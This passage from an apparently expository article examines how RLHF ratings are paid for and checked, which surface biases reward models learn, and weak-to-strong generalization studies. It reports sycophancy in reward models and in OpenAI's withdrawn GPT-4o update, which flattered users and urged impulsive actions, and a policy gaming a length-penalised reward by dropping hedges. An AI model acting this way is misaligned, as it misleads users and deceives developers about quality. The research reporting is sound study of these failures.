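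Advertised rates can also mislead. Uber recruited one worker for AI training at $150 an hour but never gave them any hours, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Credentials can be unreliable too. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. Platforms such as Outlier pay according to local custom, so someone in a low-income country can earn more through a European account. A developer who pays for a particular country's language or professional knowledge may then get ratings from somebody else.

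A higher wage also doesn't mean that experts get more time. Three minutes of work costs 80 cents from a rater paid $16 an hour and $20 from an attorney paid $400 an hour, so a developer has, if anything, more reason to hurry the attorney. Expertise should still help with mistakes that come from ignorance, but not with those that come from lacking the time to read a clause.

### What each pay scheme rewards

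A fee per task rewards speed even when the employer means to pay fairly. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) timed people in a pilot, then set fees so that someone working at the median speed would earn $15 an hour. In one experiment the fee was $7.50, which implies a median of half an hour. A participant who finished in 15 minutes would have earned $30 an hour, and one who took an hour would have earned $7.50.

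For another experiment, the team accepted only MTurk workers with at least 100 completed studies and an approval rating of at least 99%, so two rejections in 100 tasks would rule someone out. The requirement screens out careless workers, but it also gives careful ones a reason to avoid any answer that an employer might mistake for carelessness.

A bonus for quality can offset the incentive to work fast if someone can recognize quality. *CoSIm* (2022), a dataset about imagined changes to scenes, offered writers 35 cents for an item that took about two minutes, plus 2 cents for each of their first 25 high-quality items. The bonus per item rose by a cent with every further 25, so it would have matched the basic fee after 825 good items. It is harder to judge whether a rating is good, because the employer usually asked for the rating to learn which answer was better.

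Hourly pay removes the direct reward for rushing, but a time limit can bring it back. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an AI trainer called John started on $15 an hour and received a lower rate if he worked longer than the company expected. The company didn't pay him for learning time, so reading the instructions thoroughly lowered his average hourly pay. After three months he had done about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of training. Even at the full rate for all 36 hours, he averaged $11.25 an hour with training included.

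Employers also check raters' answers. Ouyang and colleagues chose their labelers partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, with a flexible cutoff at 75%. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expected content moderators to be 97% accurate and forbade them to ask one another too many questions. Limiting discussion helps keep raters' errors independent. But an accuracy target rewards raters for predicting the official answer, so the quality of their ratings depends heavily on how carefully someone worked out that answer.

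### Why a bonus for agreement favors the obvious answer

The least expensive way to set a reference answer is to use the label most raters choose. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) used this method in a project outside RLHF. Workers wrote statements that were definitely correct, possibly correct or incorrect given a text, and then labeled one another's statements. Workers risked disqualification if their labels matched the majority less than 70% of the time, or if too few of their own statements passed the check. Those whose statements passed at least 95% of the time could earn a $5 bonus each round. Using the majority label seems sensible for short statements that most people can judge correctly.

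It works badly when most people make the same mistake. Suppose a rater has studied two answers and is sure that A is better, but expects a share q of the other raters to pick B. The employer pays a bonus w for matching a randomly chosen colleague. The expected bonus is

- (1 − q)w for picking A
- qw for picking B

B pays better whenever q is more than one half. Neither expression includes the rater's own opinion. In the trap pairs from the earlier example, 70% of quick raters pick the worse answer, so a careful, honest rater would earn the bonus only 30% of the time, while someone who guessed what others would find obvious would earn it 70% of the time with less effort.

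Disqualification has a similar effect. The table shows how often two other raters would match the majority vote of five quick raters, again assuming that quick raters are right on 80% of ordinary pairs.

| Share of traps | Always picks the better answer | Always picks the answer that looks better to most people |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | 92% |
| 60% | 47% | 88% |

A 70% rule would spare the perfect rater on the easier set and dismiss them on the harder one.

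Paying for agreement also distorts the reward model trained on the ratings. If the bonus leads half the raters who recognize a trap to give the popular answer anyway, the correct answer's share falls from 30% to 15%. By the log-odds formula, the gap in the reward model's scores in favor of the worse answer then roughly doubles, from 0.85 to 1.73. It is unclear how many commercial platforms pay for agreement, so this example illustrates a risk and does not estimate actual harm.

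### Paying for something better than agreement

Planted questions are the most direct alternative. An employer mixes in some pairs that it already has trustworthy answers for and scores raters on those. Raters can't tell which pairs are scored, so they have a reason to take care with all of them.

Easy planted questions catch raters who click at random, but only difficult ones reward careful checking. Rewarding it with a bonus is expensive when raters are paid per task. Suppose checking a pair properly takes ten extra minutes, which are worth $3.33 to a rater who could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. If one pair in 20 is planted, and checking raises the chance of getting it right from 30% to 90%, each check raises the chance of earning the bonus by 0.05 × 0.6 = 3 percentage points. The bonus therefore has to be about $111 to repay the effort. The threat of losing the job might work instead, provided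 the answer key is right, but someone has to spend time writing that key.

Peer prediction tries to reward honest answers without an answer key. In a simple version, two raters judge one pair in common and other pairs separately. Each earns a point if they agree on the shared pair and loses a point if their choices on two unrelated pairs match. Two raters who always click the left-hand answer match in both cases, so they earn nothing. Two honest raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of shared pairs and match on 50% of unrelated ones, so they average 0.18 points.

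But two raters who always pick the longer answer agree on every shared pair. If the longer answer is equally likely to be on the left or the right, they match on half the unrelated pairs and average 0.5 points. This version of peer prediction penalizes mindless clicking, but it still pays raters who all judge by a surface quality such as length.

Asking each rater to also predict how the others will vote could help with traps. Suppose 30% of raters recognize a trap and correctly expect only 30% of people to choose the better answer. The other 70%, who are fooled, expect only 10% to choose it. The average prediction is 16%, but 30% actually choose the better answer, which makes it "surprisingly popular". Picking the surprisingly popular answer therefore recovers what the minority knows. This method fails if nobody recognizes the trap, or if those who do assume that everyone else will too.

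Response time may also show how much better raters think the winning answer is, which a click doesn't record. People tend to choose faster when one option seems clearly better. If five raters take ten seconds to choose A over B but two minutes to choose A over C, A probably has a bigger lead over B. But an answer can also win quickly because it looks better at a glance, and giving fast choices more weight would strengthen the bias toward such answers. Long answers also take longer to read, and paying per task makes raters hurry even when the choice is close.

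### When annotators ask an AI

An annotator under time pressure can also hand the job to a chatbot, and agreement checks could make this harder to notice. Suppose human raters are right 70% of the time and err independently, so two of them agree on 58% of pairs. If 40% of the raters instead copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time and always gives the same verdict on a pair, any two of those raters always agree. Overall agreement rises to about 65%. The ratings look more reliable although they are no more accurate, and averaging can't remove the chatbot's mistakes.

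If a hurried rater used a chatbot that knew more than they did, the ratings might improve, but they would no longer show what people think. A reward model that matched those ratings well could have learned from the chatbot's verdicts, and its developers might think it had learned human judgment.

### What slower ratings would cost

For example, 100,000 comparisons at three minutes each take 5,000 hours and, at $20 an hour, cost $100,000. At one hour each and $85 an hour, they cost $8.5 million. The price per comparison rises from $1 to $85 because each one takes 20 times as long and the rater's hourly wage is 4.25 times as high. These figures exclude platform fees and recruiting costs.

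That is a lot for one dataset, but possible in this market. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of press reports from November 2025, put Mercor's payments to professionals at more than $1.5 million a day, so the slow comparisons would cost less than six days of those payments. Labor may be a bigger obstacle, since 100,000 hours is about a year's work for 50 full-time specialists. The policy would also keep changing while they worked, so developers who wanted comparisons of its latest outputs would have to collect more.

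Most of the practical options lie between these extremes.

| Plan | Quick comparisons | Slow comparisons | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quick | 100,000 | 0 | $100,000 |
| Quick, plus a slow audit | 100,000 | 1,000 | $185,000 |
| Half the budget on each | 50,000 | 588 | $100,000 |
| All slow | 0 | 100,000 | $8,500,000 |

The audit looks worth paying for. If experts recheck 1,000 pairs drawn at random, the developer can estimate, to within about three percentage points, how often quick and slow verdicts differ. It can also see whether the changes run in one direction, which it can't learn from the number of quick ratings alone.

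Correcting the reward model is harder than measuring the bias. In the trap example, the model stops favoring the worse answer only once correct slow verdicts make up about 29% of the ratings on traps. If traps are 20% of the pairs, 50,000 quick comparisons include 10,000 traps, so the developer would need 4,000 slow verdicts on traps. It can afford only 588 slow verdicts in total. If it picked pairs at random, about 118 of those verdicts would be on traps, and each would have to count as much as 34 quick ratings. With that much weight on so few examples, the network might learn the peculiarities of those examples instead of what traps have in common.

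It would be better to aim the slow verdicts at the traps, but in this example disagreement among quick raters is a poor way to find them. With three quick raters per pair, 63% of traps produce a split vote, but so do 48% of ordinary pairs. Sending experts only the split votes would raise the share of traps among the pairs they see from 20% to about 25%, and would take three times as many quick ratings. Worse, a trap that fools nearly everyone would rarely reach an expert, because the vote on it is usually unanimous. Developers would have to send some unanimous pairs as well, perhaps those in which one answer is much longer, or in which the losing answer did better than the raters had predicted.

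## Which surface qualities reward models pick up

Sending experts the pairs in which one answer is much longer makes sense only if length misleads raters or reward models. Researchers can test a reward model for this before anyone trains a policy against it. They write two versions of an answer that differ in one feature, such as length, lists, confidence, jargon or agreement with the user, and keep the content as similar as they can. If the two versions get different scores, the feature probably caused the difference.

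People then choose between the same two versions. If both they and the model usually pick the longer one, the model repeats their bias. If they pick it only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the model picks it nearly always, the model exaggerates the bias. If they usually pick the shorter one, but the model usually picks the longer one, the model has a bias that these raters don't share.

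A reward model can appear to exaggerate raters' preferences when it does not. The log-odds result implies that if 56% of raters would pick the longer version of every pair, a perfectly fitted reward model scores the longer version higher every time. A fair test for exaggeration therefore compares the model's choices with the majority vote on each pair, not with the share of individual votes.

### Early evidence on length and flattery

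In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets. They counted how often the longer answer was preferred in the data, then measured the correlation between each model's scores and answer length among eight answers to the same prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that score and length rose exactly in step.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of score with length |
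|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | Human ratings | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | Upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (conversations) | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. If scores and lengths followed bell curves, the model would score the longer of two answers higher about 76% of the time, while raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Averaging could account for some of this difference, but the model doesn't seem to have learned much besides length. It predicted 61.5% of the raters' choices, 5.8 percentage points more than always picking the longer answer would have.

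The team also tracked individual training examples. For most of them, the scores of the two answers stayed close together, so the model had hardly learned anything from them. Where the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in the model's most confident mistakes. A fairly small set of easy examples may have taught the model to prefer longer answers.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a formula that predicted the raters' choices from those features. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same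 data. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, but the raters also rewarded truthfulness.

The team then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which had learned from human ratings of helpfulness and AI ratings of harmlessness. In each of 266 prompts, a user stated a misconception. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates how much the model favors agreement, because the bare correction gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

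Crowd workers who couldn't look anything up also favored the explained corrections, and they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. So the reward model seems to have repeated a human weakness. But the test was harder for the model than for people, because each false answer was the one that another reward model had scored highest out of 4,096 candidates. This may have selected for the kind of text that reward models overrate.

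### One feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) make the clearest comparison with human choices in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They did this for 100 questions per feature and showed each pair to three people, four reward models and three prompted AI judges.

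| Feature added | Majority of people chose that version | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and structure | About 90% | 89.5% |
| Agreement with the user | About half | Slightly less often than people |
| Extra length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

The human figures exclude ties and rest on about 90 pairs each, so they could be off by up to roughly ten points. An error that size is too small to explain the differences for length and jargon.

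The reward models followed people's choices on lists. They usually favored padded responses, which people usually disliked. They showed almost no preference for or against jargon (47.5%), though people disliked it.

A model trained on preferences may end up at odds with people because surface qualities can accompany better content in ordinary data. A longer answer often covers more, and an answer full of technical terms may come from a better source. In the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, perhaps because raters were rewarding the expertise that came with the jargon. The rewrites added jargon without expertise, and people rejected it. Different people judged the rewrites and labeled the training data, so some of the difference could be between groups of raters.

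Raters may never have made the mistake of favoring length itself, so a reward model that does may not have inherited this blind spot from them. Slower ratings of ordinary answers might not correct it. A careful expert will also prefer many long answers, for good reasons, and a reward model could still learn to favor length from those choices. It needs pairs in which the longer answer has worse content.

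The reward models chose the version that agreed with the user about as often as people did, but they contradicted the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, which the overall shares in the table don't show. The prompted judges were more clearly biased toward agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the agreeable version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

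Most of these human choices were quick ratings. Participants earned $1 for a task of three to four minutes, though they had to justify each choice in writing. For vagueness, three of the researchers made the choices instead, because the questions were about language-processing research. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the researchers on more than half the pairs. This is the study's closest comparison with a deliberate human verdict. It doesn't test style alone, though, because a vague rewrite also loses information. The researchers also knew what they were testing.

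Few studies of sycophancy include people. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and concluded that current work doesn't evaluate how people perceive it. Without such evaluation, it is hard to tell unwanted flattery from ordinary politeness.

### Newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a public leaderboard. The tests used questions with known answers instead of human choices, so they show whether a bias leads to mistakes but not whether raters share it.

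To test for length bias, the researchers gave each model a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct answer, which was either short (about 170 words) or padded (about 480). The oldest model did no better than chance at picking the correct answer when it was short, but usually picked it when it was padded, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

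All five reward models scored an answer lower when Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before it, even if the answer was wrong and the doubt was justified. Hedging the correct answer cut the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Crowd workers have a similar weakness. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, they found the fewest errors in the most assertive text. But nobody has given raters and these reward models the same hedged pairs, so it is unclear whether the models exaggerate the human bias.

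To test for sycophancy, the team kept only questions that a reward model got right on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from a user. The models switched to the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Two recent models of similar size switched 24% and 58% of the time, so newer models aren't uniformly better. Shapira and colleagues also scored answers with public reward models of several designs. They found that, for a significant portion of prompts containing a misconception, answers that agreed with it scored higher on average than answers that corrected it.

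### Biases that raters didn't teach

Some biases are hard to trace to anyone's preferences. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions among positions A to D, the reward models' results varied by 2% to 28%. The oldest model favored the last option. No rater thinks an answer is better for being option D, so the bias probably comes from the underlying language model or accidents in the training data.

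A prompted AI judge can have a more direct version of this bias, because it usually reads both answers in one prompt and may favor whichever comes first. A scalar reward model can't have this problem, because it scores each answer separately. The standard check is to ask the judge again with the order reversed. If it picks the first answer in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and does so in 600 again after the swap, at least 200 of its verdicts depended on order. Developers can treat pairs whose verdict changes as ties, or shuffle the order so that the bias becomes random noise. This is about the easiest bias to deal with, because an answer's position carries no information about its quality.

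A judge's preference for its own style is much harder to remove, since the style is part of the answer. Fein and colleagues estimated how strongly an answer reflected one language model's style by measuring how much more probable it was under that model than under several others, then compared this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but for particular language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. They also cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own family of base models slightly higher. These results concern reward models, but favoritism in a prompted judge would do the same kind of harm, especially if the policy came from the judge's family. A correlation can't prove favoritism, because one family may write better answers. Careful human verdicts on the same answers would help distinguish favoritism from a real difference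 in quality.

Written instructions don't reliably remove an AI judge's biases. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a judge built on Google's Gemma compared pairs of answers under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model to the judge's choices, with a separate weight for each named behavior, and the weight on sycophancy was positive. No human had rated those pairs. Gemma may have picked up this preference for sycophancy from human ratings earlier in its training or from ordinary text, but the result doesn't show which.

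### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update changed memory, used more recent data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

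The new model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

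A thumbs-up is about as quick as a rating can be. The trial before launch relied on much the same kind of reaction as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to showing that the reaction was misleading. The expert testers had spent much longer with the model, and their vague unease turned out to be better evidence. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the clicks. The account also suggests that the older reward signal limited flattery better than the clicks did. If so, the damage depended on which quick reactions OpenAI used and how heavily it weighted them.

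### Correcting a known bias

One way to correct a bias is to rebalance the training data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs of answers until, at each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack Exchange, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, but accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. On WebGPT, accuracy dropped to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. Some of this loss may be harmless, because the test measures agreement with raters who leaned toward longer answers. On RLCD, balancing only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

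The team got better results from a correction that targeted relevance instead of length. They added training pairs that taught the reward model to score a question's own losing answer above an answer that had won for a different question. On WebGPT, the correlation with length halved to 0.35, and accuracy rose by a point.

Evaluators can also leave the reward model alone and control for style when they analyze its choices or people's votes. They add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

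P(A preferred to B) = σ(q(A) − q(B) + γ[s(A) − s(B)])

Here s measures a feature such as length, γ is the estimated effect of that feature, and q is the quality remaining after that effect is removed. Ranking by q removes the advantage that length seems to give, even when the extra text was useful explanation.

Reward models can be trained on counterfactual pairs to teach them directly that a surface feature doesn't make an answer better. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the losing answer, and trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes with a few ordinary pairs mixed in. This brought the models' preferences closer to people's on average and barely lowered their scores on a general test. The change in how often the models contradicted the human majority was less impressive.

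| Feature | Change in contradictions (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists and structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the first two improvements are clear. The design of the pairs may be one weakness, because the feature was added to the answer that was already worse. That answer always loses, so the model can learn to penalize the feature everywhere instead of ignoring it. This would be a mistake for lists, which people liked.

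Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal state instead. They average the model's activations (the numbers inside the network) over padded answers, subtract the average over short ones, and scale the result to get a direction p that represents length. They then remove that direction from the activations h for every new answer:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

On a general test set, this cut the oldest model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method reduced the penalty for hedging. But stated confidence can also be informative, and completely removing the directions for it made the scores track correctness less well in two models. The method failed on sycophancy because the models then gave less credit for agreeing with users who were right.

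An instruction can help a little where editing fails. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. The Claude 2 reward model then selected truthful answers more often. It apparently had some relevant knowledge that its normal scores didn't reflect, which is consistent with the view that judges can exceed their raters. It still did much worse than an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

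### Biases that nobody named

All these corrections except the relevance pairs start from a feature someone chose to measure. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five style biases, including length in characters and the number of paragraphs. Tests have the same limitation, and some can't detect overcorrection. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from real public votes, keeping pairs in which the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much formatting. This avoids artificial rewrites, but a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score.

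Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model against a leading reward model and subtracted points for length:

corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With a length penalty of λ = 4, cutting 100 tokens (words or parts of words) gains four points. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Confidence and accuracy did not change without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. The model may have shortened its answers by dropping hedges, which this kind of reward model tends to give lower scores to anyway.

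A fixed set of test answers can't show whether correcting a reward model removed a bias, replaced it with another or overcorrected it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that all three outcomes can produce the same results on such a set, even if the testers know each answer's true quality. Any damage appears only in the answers a policy writes after adapting to the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced. They recommend optimizing at least two different policies against the corrected model, then checking their answers for length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

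*RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for biases that nobody has listed. It generated possible explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs, kept those that held up in tests with altered answers, and grouped them into six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Further training based on such findings improved three reward models on two bias tests and largely preserved their general accuracy. But people still have to decide which of the suspected biases really are biases. Redundant elaboration clearly is, but an answer that gives a 70% chance of rain may be better for including the number. A developer who trained the reward model to ignore the number could make the same mistake as those who overcorrected for length.

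## Do judges trained on weak labels recover better verdicts?

Most experiments on weak-to-strong generalization follow the same plan. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, have it label new examples, and train a larger model on those labels. They also train a second copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Burns and colleagues call this copy's performance the ceiling, and measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

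PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 63% and the ceiling model 75%, the student has recovered 3 of the 15 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 20%. The score is zero if the student only matches its supervisor and negative if it does worse.

A reward model can have a good average PGR and still do worse than its raters on the pairs that matter most here. In the earlier trap example, a single quick rater was right on 70% of all pairs and the fitted reward model on 80%. Suppose a model trained on deliberate verdicts were right on 90% of both ordinary pairs and traps. The reward model's PGR would then be 50% overall but −50% on the traps, because raters were right on 30% of them and the reward model was right on none.

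### Language tasks and reward models

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and reward modeling with comparisons that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
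| Chess puzzles | From near zero to over 40%, depending on the supervisor | Clear gains from training a chain of increasingly large models |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | About 10–20 percentage points more |

The improvement on language datasets came from the confidence term described earlier, which rewards a student for confidence in its own predictions. In reward modeling, the student did better when it was first trained to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without seeing which answers people preferred. Adding early stopping at the best moment brought the figure to 30–40%, but the team needed the correct labels to find that moment.

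The task closest to this dispute therefore had the worst results, and Burns and colleagues list the reason as an open question. Random errors in the test labels can't easily explain it. If a share ε of those labels is wrong at random, a judge with true accuracy a will score

ε + (1 − 2ε)a

Every difference between two judges shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, so this factor cancels out of the PGR, but a bias that the labels share remains.

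The "correct" labels in the reward-modeling test were the human labelers' own choices, so a student with a PGR of 100% would only have matched an ordinary reward model. The experiment tested whether a large model could recover human ratings from a small model's imitation of them. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can surpass people in any of the three senses of "exceed".

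The language datasets had answer keys, so they are more informative. A small model mislabels an example the same way every time, and a student can only beat it by being right on some of the examples it mislabels. Taken at face value, this supports the more demanding claim that a judge can be right where most of its raters are wrong. But that depends on whether a small model's mistakes resemble those of hurried people. The experiments also did not test whether a judge stays accurate when a policy trains against it, which the team left for future work.

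### When mistakes are easy to copy

In the language tests, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to reproduce. If so, students might do much worse with errors that are very easy to predict, such as those caused by a preference for long or confident answers.

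The researchers tested this with simple classifiers on science questions. Each supervisor used only some of the features that the student could see, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisor. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was far more accurate than the labels it learned from.

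They then combined the two by adding random errors to one supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, which means it removed the added errors and kept the supervisor's own mistakes. If the first position is right, the same will happen with human ratings.

A more extreme test added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" (or "incorrect"). The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost zero. With the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to about 5%, though this varied a good deal between tasks. Reward models aren't told what the raters think, but a very capable judge may be able to infer what a hurried person would prefer from the two answers alone, which would put it in nearly the same position.

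Burns and colleagues also worry that their results look too good because their models had read a great deal of human writing, probably including answers to questions like those in the tests. A future model supervised by people may need knowledge that nobody has written down. This is a serious problem for research on superhuman AI, but it matters less for quick ratings, because a judge that uses textbooks and expert discussions has a fair advantage over a hurried rater who lacks them.

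"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. One of these models, trained on the labels of an older network that was right 56.6% of the time, reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. So a student model can use knowledge that it never saw as labeled answers.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Developers could also avoid training on labels that people get wrong. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only on the easier problems (levels 1 to 3 of 5) in a set of competition mathematics, then used them to judge solutions at every level. Their main reward models scored each step of a solution as well as the final answer.

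Reward models worked well for choosing among many attempts. When a model with 34 billion parameters made 256 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, it solved 46.0% of the test problems. With 1,024 attempts, and votes weighted by the reward model's scores, it solved 52.5%. The numbers of attempts differ, but Sun and colleagues report that weighted voting consistently beat plain voting, and by more on harder problems. In programming, using a reward model trained on introductory exercises to pick the best of 16 programs raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% with a single attempt to 10.7%, and the share of competition problems from zero to 3%.

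Training a smaller policy against the reward model had much less effect on hard problems. These are the results with human labels for the steps:

| Training of the policy | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Rewarded for correct final answers to easy problems | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Trained on all problems, with the reward model judging the hard ones | 45.4% | 14.9% |

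The test had roughly 260 hard problems, so the last step amounts to about two problems. The team also decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on a separate set of problems with known answers, which a developer can't do where no answers exist. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a judge stays accurate under training, but better evidence that a judge can be useful on problems harder than any that people labeled for it.

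Judging may carry over to harder problems better than solving does. Burns and colleagues trained models to find the best move in easy chess puzzles, but the training did not improve their results on hard puzzles. Sun and colleagues expected judging to carry over better because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

Their method assumes that people label the easy problems well, so it doesn't test what happens when labels are biased. Applying it to quick ratings would require finding the pairs that raters judge reliably. Difficulty is a poor guide to which pairs those are, because a misleading pair looks easy to the raters it misleads.

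### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

A reward model also has to judge answers unlike those it learned from. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used two families of models and six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A teacher with 1 to 2 billion parameters learned from half of a dataset's training comparisons and relabeled the other half. A student with 8 billion parameters then learned from the new labels. The researchers tested the teacher and student on the same dataset and on the two others about the same quality.

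They conclude that success on familiar data can hide failure elsewhere, but in their tests the plainly trained student's advantage over its teacher did carry over to unfamiliar data, though unevenly. Averaged over all the tests, the student beat its teacher by 1.2 percentage points on familiar data and 2.4 points on unfamiliar data, and it was ahead in 22 of the 24 unfamiliar tests.

The student's accuracy fell 1.0 point short of the ceiling on familiar data and 6.4 points short on unfamiliar data. However, Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 points of the larger shortfall to the weak labels. The rest would have remained even if the student had learned from the original ratings, so it is a problem for reward models in general.

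The PGR can also be misleading when there is hardly any gap to recover. One student in the study scored 1,537.5% because its teacher and the ceiling were only about 0.08 points apart. In five of the twelve tests on familiar data, the plainly trained student did better than the copy trained on the original ratings. This could be chance, since some of the gaps were tiny, or the teacher may have averaged out some of the noise in those ratings.

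In the Llama family, where the gaps were larger, students recovered between 32% and 146% of them, much more than the 10% that Burns and colleagues found. This may be because Le and colleagues started with chat models, which had already been through post-training, while Burns and colleagues started with models that had only been pretrained. The weak labels may have mainly brought out preferences that the chat models had already learned.

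Le and colleagues got further improvement by discouraging the student from changing too much. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and added a penalty for drifting from its internal state:

loss = mismatch with the teacher's labels + λ × drift

Here drift is the average squared difference between the two models' activations as they read the same answers, and λ sets the size of the penalty. When a Llama student learned from HelpSteer3, the penalty raised its lead over its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 1.5 to 8.2 points. This is encouraging for the second position because it suggests that the model had useful concepts before training and that training on weak labels without the penalty damaged them. But with the same two datasets, a Qwen student ended up 2.6 points behind its teacher even with the penalty.

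All these tests scored judges against ordinary preference labels, some of them written by AI. The results can be evidence that a judge predicts such labels better than its supervisor does, but not that it corrects a bias in them.

Sometimes the supervisor has to judge unfamiliar material, as when a rater who knows about recipes compares legal advice. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had a small image model label pictures distorted in 19 ways that it hadn't learned to handle. For 11 of the 19 distortions, the stronger model trained on those labels did worse than the small model.

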